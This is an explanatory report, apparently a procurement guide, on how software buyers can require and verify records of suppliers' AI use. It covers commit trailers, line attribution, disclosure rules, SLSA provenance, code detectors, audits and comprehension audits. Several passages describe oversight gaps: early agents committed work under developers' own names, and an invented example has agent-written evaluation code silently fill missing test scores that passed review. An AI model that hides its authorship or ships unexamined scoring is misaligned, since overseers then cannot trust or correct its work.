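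A transcript doesn't show whether the developer later rewrote the code or threw it away. In *Agentic process evidence*, a proposal from the software company JFrog, Kainan and Hershman (2026) call a transcript with no recorded outcome "only a pile of logs". They propose that the firm sign a statement for each saved change, listing the sessions that affected it and the person accountable for it. Their format makes the name of the AI model optional, but a buyer would want to require it. They describe the design but don't report anyone using it.

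Transcripts are often kept on a developer's laptop, and some tools delete them after a few weeks unless somebody changes the setting. Storing them costs little, but they contain whatever the developers pasted, so the firm has another copy of any passwords and personal data to protect. They are also tedious to read, but a buyer should ask for the original transcripts rather than AI summaries. A team that used AI to summarise transcripts from scientific software development, under the nuclear industry's quality rules, found that the summaries shortened or obscured what the agent had decided (*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026)).

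### Commit trailers

Most developers track changes to their code with a system called Git. Each time they save a set of changes, Git stores a commit, which contains the changes, an author, a time and a message. The message can end with a line called a commit trailer, such as "Assisted-by", which can name an AI tool.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" trailer to its commits. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected about 7.8 million such commits from GitHub over 13 months. Other agents appear as the commit's author, add a line such as "Generated by", or leave no mark, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Trailers take almost no effort because the tool writes them, and they are included when a buyer receives the full Git history.

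But a trailer can be wrong. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Microsoft's VS Code editor for a time credited Copilot as co-author even for users who had disabled its AI features. Missing trailers are more common. A developer can delete the trailer, commit the agent's work by hand, or lose trailers by squashing several commits into one and rewriting the message. In a mathematics project where language models wrote all the code, the early agents committed their work under the developers' own names, and only 28.4% of the commits carried an AI marker (*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026)).

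One sentence in a settings file can also turn trailers off for a whole team. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that among projects whose files have rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid AI attribution and 3.5% require it. A buyer should ask for a copy of the supplier's instruction file, which takes a minute to read.

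The association also needs to distinguish a commit that a person wrote from one that nobody labelled. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) describes a university course that solved this by requiring an "Agent:" trailer, which students filled in with "none" if they had used no tool. A commit without the trailer then counts as undeclared. The firm could adopt the same rule and set its Git server to reject commits that lack the trailer.

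### Should the trailer name the model?

In July 2026, developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, argued about whether to name the AI model used to help write code. In a message to the project's mailing list, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for doing so. The project could find the code that came from a particular model if a court ruled against that model on copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet couldn't say whether the names would ever prove useful for either purpose. Other developers objected that the names were free advertising, and the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance now asks only for "Assisted-by: LLM".

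A buyer has more reason than the kernel developers to want the model's name. Whether an AI company will help with a copyright claim depends on which tool and account the supplier used, so if the record says only "LLM", the buyer can't tell which company's terms apply. The buyer may have to insist on getting the name. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wrote in the same debate that he knew of companies that refuse to let the model's name be shown.

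### Marking individual lines

A trailer covers a whole commit, which might contain 300 lines from an agent and 20 from a person. Developers can't always tell afterwards which lines are which. One of eight developers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) described trying to commit after every AI change, but found it "annoying" and often forgot. Line-by-line records are therefore practical only if software makes them.

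*Agent Trace* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, is a proposed format for recording how code was written. It marks ranges of lines in each file as human, AI, mixed or unknown, with optional fields for the model and a link to the conversation. It doesn't cover copyright ownership, and it leaves open where to store the records and what to do when developers reorganise their Git history.

Git AI, an open-source tool, stores a record of which lines AI agents wrote. Agents mark their lines as they write, and at each commit the tool combines the marks into a log and attaches it as a Git note, a text that Git keeps separately from the commit. According to Git AI's *agent blame* page, the attributions survive when developers reorder or squash commits.

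Because a note is separate, someone can also change or delete it without altering the commit. Git doesn't copy notes by default when someone clones a project, so the association could receive the whole history without the line-by-line records. A contract that asks for those records should mention Git notes.

Human edits make the results less exact than they look. *Tracybot* (2026), a similar tool, still credits the agent if a developer only renames a variable or tidies the formatting. It scores how similar the old and new versions are, and by default the agent keeps the credit if the score is above 0.75. The firm can change that threshold, so a claim that AI wrote 60% of the code depends partly on where the threshold is set.

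There is no clear evidence that any of these line-by-line systems is widely used. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules agent among the format's supporters, and Git AI says it works with twelve agents. But these are toolmakers, and nobody seems to have published a count of the software firms that use the systems. The consultancy Thoughtworks, which regularly rates new technologies, placed both Agent Trace and Git AI in its "Assess" category in April 2026, and Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) describes only "early interest". The published version of the Agent Trace format is still 0.1.0, a request for comments. In July, Spinellis's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposed another set of labels, which include the task and the amount of text the model processed.

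A buyer would do better to require trailers everywhere and line-by-line records only for a component where authorship matters, such as code it hopes to own outright. The main difficulty is getting every developer, including the freelancer, to install the tool.

### What open-source projects ask contributors to disclose

The next record is the pull request for the cancellation screen, where the developer can describe the agent's part in the work. Open-source projects are the closest working example of disclosure rules at this stage, since they accept code from strangers.

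*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) identifies 281 AI policies among the 2,000 most popular GitHub projects and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these, 137 (48.8%) require disclosure, 131 (46.6%) give no guidance on it and 13 (4.6%) explicitly don't require it. ClickHouse, a database project in the last group, compares AI to a keyboard, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026).

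Projects that ask contributors to disclose AI use differ in what they want disclosed and where. Most policies that specify a place use the pull request description, and some use the commit message. A buyer with an ordinary copy of the code's history won't see the pull request description, because it is stored on the hosting service and not in Git. The most common requirement is a description of how the contributor used AI, and the second most common is the tool's name. Few policies require the model version. The Python library Requests tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags and take full ownership of every line. If the repairs system includes Requests, the lack of AI tags in that library's history is not evidence that people wrote its code.

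Kornia, a library for computer vision, has a three-level scale that would suit a contract:

- **Human-written:** no AI involved.
- **AI-assisted:** AI helped, for example with autocomplete or drafts.
- **AI-generated:** an agent produced most of the code.

The cancellation screen would be AI-generated, and a function that the developer typed with autocomplete would be AI-assisted. Developers can choose a level in seconds, without inventing a percentage. Kornia admits that the line between the upper two levels is fuzzy and promises not to punish anyone over it. A buyer should likewise penalize only missing or knowingly false answers. The lowest level also needs clear wording. PicoClaw, another project with three levels, defines its lowest as code that a person led, with AI providing "suggestions or none at all", so that label doesn't show whether the contributor used AI.

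### Do contributors comply?

Records mostly don't seem to show how code was written. In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) looked at eight scientific Python projects whose pull request forms ask about AI. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests between January and September 2026 included an AI disclosure. Among eleven quantum computing projects, three of which ask about AI, the median was 0.43%.

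Some of the remaining contributors will have worked without AI, so nobody can calculate an exact compliance rate. But in the team's survey of quantum software users, 715 of the 917 people who answered a question about AI said they used it for quantum tasks, so 0.43% is very hard to believe as a measure of use. A single careful person can also distort the figures. In one project, the same maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure.

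The Linux kernel has had similar trouble with its tag for disclosing AI use, although a patch to its contributor guide includes a warning that leaving out the tag may impede acceptance. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of version 7.2, about 5% of the total, and complained of "widespread ignoring of the disclosure rule". He wanted the project either to enforce the rule or to drop it. In his patch of 22 July, he noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting code. Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, has voted to make disclosure optional and quality mandatory, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

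A paying customer has more power than a volunteer project because it can hold back a milestone payment. But these figures suggest that adding a box to a form does little by itself. The firm's hosting service should block a pull request from being merged until the developer has chosen a level.

### Review sign-offs

When a colleague approves the pull request, the hosting service stores the reviewer's account name, the time and usually the version approved. This shows who accepted responsibility for the change. Producing this record honestly takes more of a developer's time than producing the others. It is also one of the easiest to lose, because the approvals may not move with the code if the firm closes its account or changes hosting service. Exporting them at each milestone takes a few minutes.

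The kernel also uses a "Signed-off-by" line, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. Its guidance forbids AI agents to add this line, since only a person can make that legal certification, and requires the person signing to review all the AI-generated code. The association could ask for the same line, which would attach a named person to the firm's promises about licences.

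It should also specify who may approve. The nuclear quality rules require verification by someone other than the originator, and the team treated the person directing the agent as the originator. Without such a rule, a developer could prompt the agent, approve the result and count that as human review.

### One release, from source to signed file

So far the association has records about source code, but what it runs is a finished program. Build provenance links the two. It is a signed statement, or attestation, of which source a program came from and which system built it. Most build provenance follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework, and uses a format from in-toto, a related project for signed statements about steps in making software. For release 1.1 of the repairs system, with the new cancellation screen, it would work like this:

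1. The developer merges the approved change, and Git computes a hash that identifies that exact version of the source.
2. The firm's build service, which runs on a hosting company's machines, fetches that version, installs the packages it needs and produces the release as a single file.
3. The service computes the hash of the file.
4. The service writes the attestation. The "subject" is the file's name and hash, the "predicate type" identifies the statement as SLSA provenance, and the "predicate" contains the details, including the source version, the build instructions and the identity of the build service.
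5. The service signs the attestation. It can use Sigstore, a signing system that issues short-lived keys tied to an identity and enters each signature in a public log.
6. The firm delivers the file and the attestation. The association's technical adviser recomputes the file's hash, checks the signature, and confirms that the source and the build service are the expected ones.

If a developer had instead built the release on a laptop and added an unreviewed change, the last check would fail, because the build service would not have signed that file. SLSA's build levels describe how hard the provenance is to fake. Level 1 requires only that it exist, level 2 requires a hosted service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build, so that the firm can't forge the provenance through its own build instructions. A firm that already uses a hosted build service may need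 only a few lines of configuration to reach level 2.

The attestation has no field for who or what wrote the source, so it would have the same form if an agent had written the whole system. Kainan and Hershman point out that the signature also does not show that the statement is complete or true. Build provenance is still useful because it shows that the Git history the association inspects belongs to the program it runs. Without it, the firm could show a carefully labelled history and deliver a different program.

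SLSA version 1.2, published in late 2025, added a separate set of levels for source code. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 requires a protected history and an attestation for each new version. Level 3 requires the hosting service to enforce the organisation's own rules continuously, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer's approval doesn't count.

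None of the levels requires a developer to disclose AI use. But a firm working at level 3 could require an Agent line in every commit, and the attestations could then show that the hosting service had enforced this rule. They would not show whether the lines were truthful. Level 4 is a heavy burden for a six-person firm, and more reasonable for its payment and login code than for a help page.

### Which records to ask for, and for how long

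A buyer of custom software can require all of these records in the contract. A buyer of off-the-shelf software usually can't see the source code, so it should focus on provenance and the vendor's written answers about its practices.

| Record | Bespoke contract | Off-the-shelf vendor | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git history with AI trailers and notes | A full copy at each milestone | A written answer on whether it labels AI-written changes | Life of the software plus six years |
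| AI level and human approval for each change | An export at each milestone | Its review policy, and whether a person must approve each change | Life of the software plus six years |
| Agent instruction files and account settings | A copy at each milestone | The types of AI account its developers may use | Life of the software plus six years |
| Session logs | Supplier keeps them and shows them on request | Not realistic | Two years after acceptance, or until a dispute ends |
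| Build provenance | With every release, at SLSA build level 2 or above | The same, for software the customer installs | Life of the software plus six years |

The six years match the usual English time limit for suing over a breach of contract. Session logs are kept for less time because they may contain personal data, which UK law doesn't let firms keep longer than they need. The firm can give the association a hash of each log at every milestone, so both sides can later check that nobody has changed the log. Customers of a cloud service never receive a file to check, so the most they can usually get is the vendor's statement of which SLSA level the service meets, preferably with an auditor's report.

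## Can a buyer check whether the supplier is telling the truth?

Most of the records a buyer receives come from the supplier, so a buyer that suspects a lie needs other ways to check. How much it can verify depends on the supplier's claim, because "we used no AI" and "we used AI as we told you" need different evidence.

Suppose the six-person firm tells the housing association that it used no AI on the rent accounting system. If the association's technical adviser finds a commit that an AI agent signed, the firm will need to explain it. But if the adviser searches the whole history and finds no sign of AI, that doesn't prove the firm told the truth. The developers may have used no AI, they may have used a tool that leaves no mark, or somebody may have removed the marks before delivery.

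Suppose the firm says that its developers used one listed agent, on a business account, for everything except the payment module. The adviser can compare this with the commits, the account settings and the agent's usage reports. If the agent's name appears throughout the commit history except in changes to the payment module, the firm's claim becomes more believable. But the firm has also implied that nobody used any other tool, which is as hard to prove as a promise that nobody used AI.

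### What a search of the code's history finds

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), Khosravani and Mockus ran the largest search for signs of AI, covering more than 180 million repositories, where projects keep their code and its history. They looked in four places and checked samples of the matches by hand. An adviser could run the same searches on one supplier's code in an afternoon.

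| Where to look | Example | Matches that were genuine | What the search misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account that made the commit | Claude's own account | 100% | Agents that work under a developer's name |
| The commit message | A line naming Claude as co-author | 90.5% | Tools that add no such line |
| The developer's name | "(aider)" after the name, for the Aider tool | 86.8% | Most other tools |
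| Configuration files | A file of instructions for Copilot | 92.0% | Developers who never wrote such a file |

No single search was enough to find the commits written with AI. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to late 2025, but only 28,154 of them (3.3%) came from Claude's own account. In the commits they collected up to December 2024, fewer than 0.5% carried any mark of GitHub Copilot, although its instruction file appeared in 92,276 projects.

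The results also depend on whether the buyer sees pull requests. Another research team counted 814,522 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its mark. Codex's work usually arrives through squashed pull requests, which lose the agent's name. An adviser who receives only the Git history could miss nearly everything Codex did, so the association should also ask for an export of the pull requests.

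Some matches are false, such as when a search for Claude in authors' names finds people called Claude. A genuine configuration file doesn't prove that anyone used the tool, since only 63.6% of the projects with a Claude file also had a commit with Claude's mark. Commit trailers can also be wrong, as when VS Code mistakenly credited Copilot. One trace is a good reason to question a supplier that promised no AI, but dozens of traces over several months are much harder to explain away.

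The absence of AI traces is much weaker evidence about whether a supplier used AI. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. About 17% of the pull requests from April to June 2026 showed signs of AI. They call this a minimum, because inline suggestions, unlabelled tools and squashed commits leave no trace. They also excluded organisations with almost no visible AI use, because tools or policies might have hidden it.

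The study also followed 337 regular contributors, 135 of whom showed no sign of using AI. The median amount of code those 135 people submitted still rose to 2.3 times its early 2024 level. Some may just have been busier, but many were probably using AI that the searches couldn't detect.

Both studies looked at open-source projects. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for commercial suppliers' private code, where labelling could be better or worse.

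### Can a person tell by reading the code?

A buyer's adviser may not recognise AI-written code by reading it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 people, mostly students, tried to find and fix bugs in three small Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot. The researchers told half of them where the code came from. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised it was AI-generated.

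This is only modest evidence about how well an expert who suspected AI use would do. Nobody had asked the participants to look for AI, and 12 of the 28 had just finished an introductory Java course. Copilot has also changed a great deal since the study.

Once participants knew that AI had written the code, they noticed that it had more comments and clearer names than they were used to, repeated itself, and contained mistakes they thought no person would make, such as giving a lion feathers. But careful programmers also write comments and choose clear names, so these are poor evidence that a supplier lied. Strange mistakes are better evidence, though current tools probably make fewer of them.

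People who were told about the AI did repair the code better, fixing 57.7% of the bugs on average, against 44.6% for those who weren't told. They also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. With so few people, the true difference could be a lot smaller, but it makes sense that reviewers do better when they know which kinds of mistake to expect.

Tang and colleagues' result gives the association a practical reason to want a true answer, even if it doesn't object to AI. It should pass the firm's milestone statements to whoever will test and maintain the system, because they are of little use if procurement staff just file them away.

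### How good are the detectors?

A detector is a program that scores how closely a piece of code resembles AI output. Whoever runs it chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more AI-written code but also flags more human-written code.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested detectors on code from recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human-written files. At that setting, six older methods, most of which rely on AI code being more predictable than human code, caught fewer than 1% of the files containing AI code. The team's own method caught about 48% on average.

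That method trains two versions of the same language model for code, one on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. For each word or symbol in a new file, it compares the probabilities that the two versions assign. If the version trained on AI-written files assigns consistently higher probabilities, the file gets a high score. Some code, such as a standard opening line, is predictable whoever writes it, and comparing the two versions cancels out that effect.

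The detector did as well on code from four models absent from its training as on code from the models it was trained on. It did much worse on human-written files in which AI had filled gaps. On those files, its best version scored 50.4 out of 100 on a combined accuracy measure, while calling every file human would have scored 39.8. Autocomplete fills gaps in much the same way, so a supplier whose developers relied on it would often go undetected.

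Xu and colleagues also ran the detector on 19,445 files from projects that began before 2022, when few developers used AI. It wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files, depending on the version. That is a good result, but the rate for the worst programming language was roughly ten times the average. The detector was far less reliable on single lines, wrongly flagging 17% of them. If people had written all 20,000 lines of the rent system, a report highlighting suspicious lines could mark about 3,500 of them.

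Detectors also tend to do worse on data that their developers didn't collect. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026), a test set from the American bank Capital One, consists of Python files that mix human and AI lines, as a company's own code often does. The bank's researchers tried two detectors, and the better one scored 0.56 out of 1 at identifying AI lines. Xu and colleagues ran their detector on the same files without retraining it. At a 1% false alarm rate, its best version caught 19.1% of the files that contained AI code.

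Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million samples of code from people and 77 AI models for *AICD Bench*. In one test they trained detectors on Python, Java and C++ and tested them on other languages and other kinds of program. They judged the performance "far below practical usability", particularly on unfamiliar material and on code that people and AI had written together. A buyer whose system is written in PHP should therefore ask whether the detector's maker has tested it on PHP.

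A buyer can't rely on a detector built for essays and emails to identify AI-written code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that seven detectors designed for ordinary text had serious problems with code.

Choosing the detector's threshold is also difficult. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) points out that the best threshold varies between datasets and is hard to find without samples that people have labelled. The association could ask the firm for code that its developers wrote before 2021 and see how much of it the detector flags. But that code may belong to other clients, and a young firm won't have any.

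Suppliers can also defeat detectors on purpose.

### Can a buyer end a contract because of a detector?

Suppose 100 suppliers promise to use no AI, and 30 of them break the promise. A detector catches 80% of those 30 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 70. These rates are illustrative, since the published tests measure files and lines, not suppliers. The detector would flag 31 suppliers, of which 24 broke the promise and 7 kept it, and would miss 6 that broke it. If the buyer ended the contract of every flagged supplier, almost a quarter of those it dropped would have kept their promise.

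The share of honest suppliers among those flagged depends heavily on how many broke the promise in the first place.

| Suppliers that broke the promise | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 8 | 9 | 53% |
| 30 of 100 | 24 | 7 | 23% |
| 60 of 100 | 48 | 4 | 8% |

An English civil court needs to be satisfied only that a breach is more likely than not, and 24 out of 31 is about 77%. But that percentage assumes that 30 suppliers broke the promise, and a real buyer doesn't know this number. If only ten did, a flagged supplier is more likely to be honest than not. A judge would also want evidence about this supplier's work, and a buyer that ends a contract without good grounds may owe the supplier damages for lost profit.

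The more files a buyer checks, the more likely the detector is to wrongly flag at least one. If people wrote all 200 files in a system and the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each, there is about an 87% chance that it flags at least one, assuming the errors are independent. A rule that treats any flagged file as a breach would therefore accuse most honest suppliers. If the detector flags 60 of the 200 files, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a firm's house style or an unusual programming language could still cause many false flags.

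Neither the supplier nor the buyer should accept a clause that makes an AI detector's result conclusive. If the buyer ended the contract because of that result, it could have to defend a wrongful termination claim with evidence it can't explain. A detector is more useful for choosing which files to ask the supplier about.

Suppliers may not answer truthfully. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* counted 20 decisions in 2025 about people who had misused AI in legal filings in American procurement disputes. Three of the litigants admitted using a language model, and eight denied it implausibly. For the rest, the public documents don't show whether anyone asked. These litigants had already been caught, so they aren't typical suppliers, but their denials show that a buyer should expect little from asking after trouble starts.

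The tribunals mostly caught undisclosed AI use through citations to cases that don't exist, which anyone can check. The nearest equivalent in code is a call to a library that doesn't exist or an answer copied from the specification's example. Either fault would justify rejecting the work, whoever wrote it. The law firm says that software for detecting AI writing is unreliable.

### What an audit can reach

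An audit lets the association check more than the code. Its auditor could compare the firm's list of AI tools with subscription invoices, expense claims, the users on each business account and the extensions installed in the developers' editors. If the firm pays for an agent that isn't on the list, the auditor can ask why. The firm may have bought it for another client, though, so an invoice alone doesn't show that anyone used the agent on the rent system.

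An audit is weakest on tools the firm doesn't pay for. If the freelancer who writes the mobile app uses a personal chatbot account on a personal laptop, the account won't appear in the firm's invoices. The contract can extend the audit right to the freelancer, but few freelancers will let a client's auditor search a laptop that holds private messages and other clients' work. The firm must also protect its other clients' secrets, so it will reasonably insist on showing only the records for this project.

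Usage reports from the AI company can be better evidence than the supplier's own records, because the supplier didn't write them. Business accounts for coding tools often let an administrator see who used the tool and when. If the firm says a developer wrote the payment module by hand, but the report shows she used an agent heavily that week, the association can ask what she used it for. She may have been working for another client. The report is much more useful if the firm gives the association's project its own workspace, where the tool allows this, because other clients' work then doesn't appear in it.

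The association should view these reports on the AI company's website during a call with the firm, instead of accepting a spreadsheet the firm exported. Even a genuine report covers only one account, so it can support the firm's claim that it used a listed tool as described, but it can't show whether the firm also used tools outside that account.

For a six-person firm, a full audit could take several days of staff time, which the association will pay for through a higher price. It makes more sense to check the account settings and user list at each milestone, which takes a few minutes, and to save the full audit for when something looks inconsistent.

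### Work inside the buyer's own systems

The association could instead make developers work on computers that it controls, usually through a remote desktop. It would decide which editor and AI tools they can use and hold the logs itself. A developer who tried to paste a tenant's record into an unapproved chatbot might find the website blocked. The logs would be better evidence than an audit because the firm could not edit them before handing them over. This arrangement also helps keep confidential data in one place.

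Requiring developers to work in an approved system can't prove that nobody used AI. A developer can use AI on another computer at the same desk and type in what it suggests. People can also work outside the approved system without much planning, as Deloitte's team did when it used other AI tools for the citations.

There are drawbacks too. Developers lose the setup they are used to, the buyer needs someone to run the system, and if it breaks down, the supplier will blame the buyer for the delay. A bank that already gives contractors remote desktops can add coding work to them fairly cheaply. The housing association probably can't, except perhaps for the few days when somebody needs to move live tenants' records into the new system.

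### Asking developers to explain their code

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more formal version of the acceptance walkthrough, called a comprehension audit, for companies that develop the most advanced AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can.

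Their paper gives an invented example of a team that has built a program to test versions of an AI model and automatically promote the best one. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, the automated tests pass, and a colleague has reviewed every change. The team leader explains the design well and gives good reasons for it. An auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early. The leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking, but a colleague checks the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

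The auditor had to study the code before asking the follow-up question that exposed the problem. The association's adviser could do the same with the rent system. The developer will have prepared to explain how the system records a payment, so the adviser should also ask what happens if a tenant pays twice, or if the bank reverses a payment after the month's accounts have closed. The developer should then show where the code handles each case.

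Review records can help the adviser choose what to ask about. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines by June 2026 than in early 2024. Pull requests with signs of AI got comments at 36% of the early 2024 rate, and those without such signs at 46%. A lack of comments doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless, but if the firm's named reviewer approved 2,000 lines of login code without a single comment, the adviser should ask about that code first.

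Interviewing developers about the code tests whether they understand it, not whether they wrote it. A developer who read an agent's code carefully can pass, and one who wrote the code by hand eight months ago may have forgotten how it works. A poor interview therefore doesn't show that the supplier lied about using no AI. It is much better evidence that the supplier broke a promise of human review, because a reviewer who can't explain the code soon after approving it probably didn't review it properly. Even then, the adviser should allow for nerves and for developers who aren't working in their first language.

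Bodkin and colleagues accept that people could cram before an interview, and they rely partly on short notice to prevent it. Cramming matters less to a buyer, because a developer who spends a weekend learning how the login code works will then understand it, at least for a while. The more serious risk is that a developer reads answers from an AI tool during a video call, so the association should hold the interview in person or ask the developer to share the whole screen.

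Nobody has yet tried these audits in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest research on adapting them to ordinary software. The association would also need an adviser who can read the code well enough to notice a wrong answer.

### When the evidence itself is false

All of these checks become less useful if someone has altered the documents. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026) reports that Venergy, a construction management company, claimed about $4.23 million from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for delays to a contract. During the dispute, Venergy handed over several years of audited financial statements. The VA's expert couldn't reconcile them with information the department already had, and the VA alleged that someone had used electronic white boxes to hide parts of three statements.

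The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between US agencies and their contractors, found that Venergy may have used Grok, an AI tool, to alter the documents. The evidence that AI was involved is thin. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who was keen on Grok had access to the executive's Adobe Acrobat account, but didn't know whether that person had changed anything. Covering text with a white box doesn't require AI either. The board was much more certain that, if the VA hadn't noticed the changes, it would have had to defend itself against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million. The board dismissed the whole $4.23 million claim as a sanction, but Venergy's appeal against the termination of its contract continues.

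A software supplier could similarly edit a usage report, backdate a review or rewrite a Git history before handing it over. The VA caught the changes because it had other information to compare the statements with, and a software buyer can arrange to have that too. If the association copies the Git history at every milestone, the firm can't rewrite an old commit undetected, because changing a commit also changes its hash and the hash of every commit after it. The association should also save its own copy of each usage report. These copies won't expose a record that was false from the beginning, but the firm would have to falsify it before knowing what the association would ask.

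Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, told Washington Technology that detecting AI-driven fraud depends on whistleblowers or on something "so obviously bad that a human can detect it". The buyer can make it easier for the supplier's developers to report false statements by giving them a named contact and making the supplier promise not to punish anyone who does.

The board also noted that Venergy hadn't contacted the former employee or investigated who altered the statements. The association's contract can require the firm to investigate when two records disagree, to say who had access to them, and to question anyone with access who has since left. The contract can also let the association withhold the next milestone payment if the firm refuses, without proving who changed the record.
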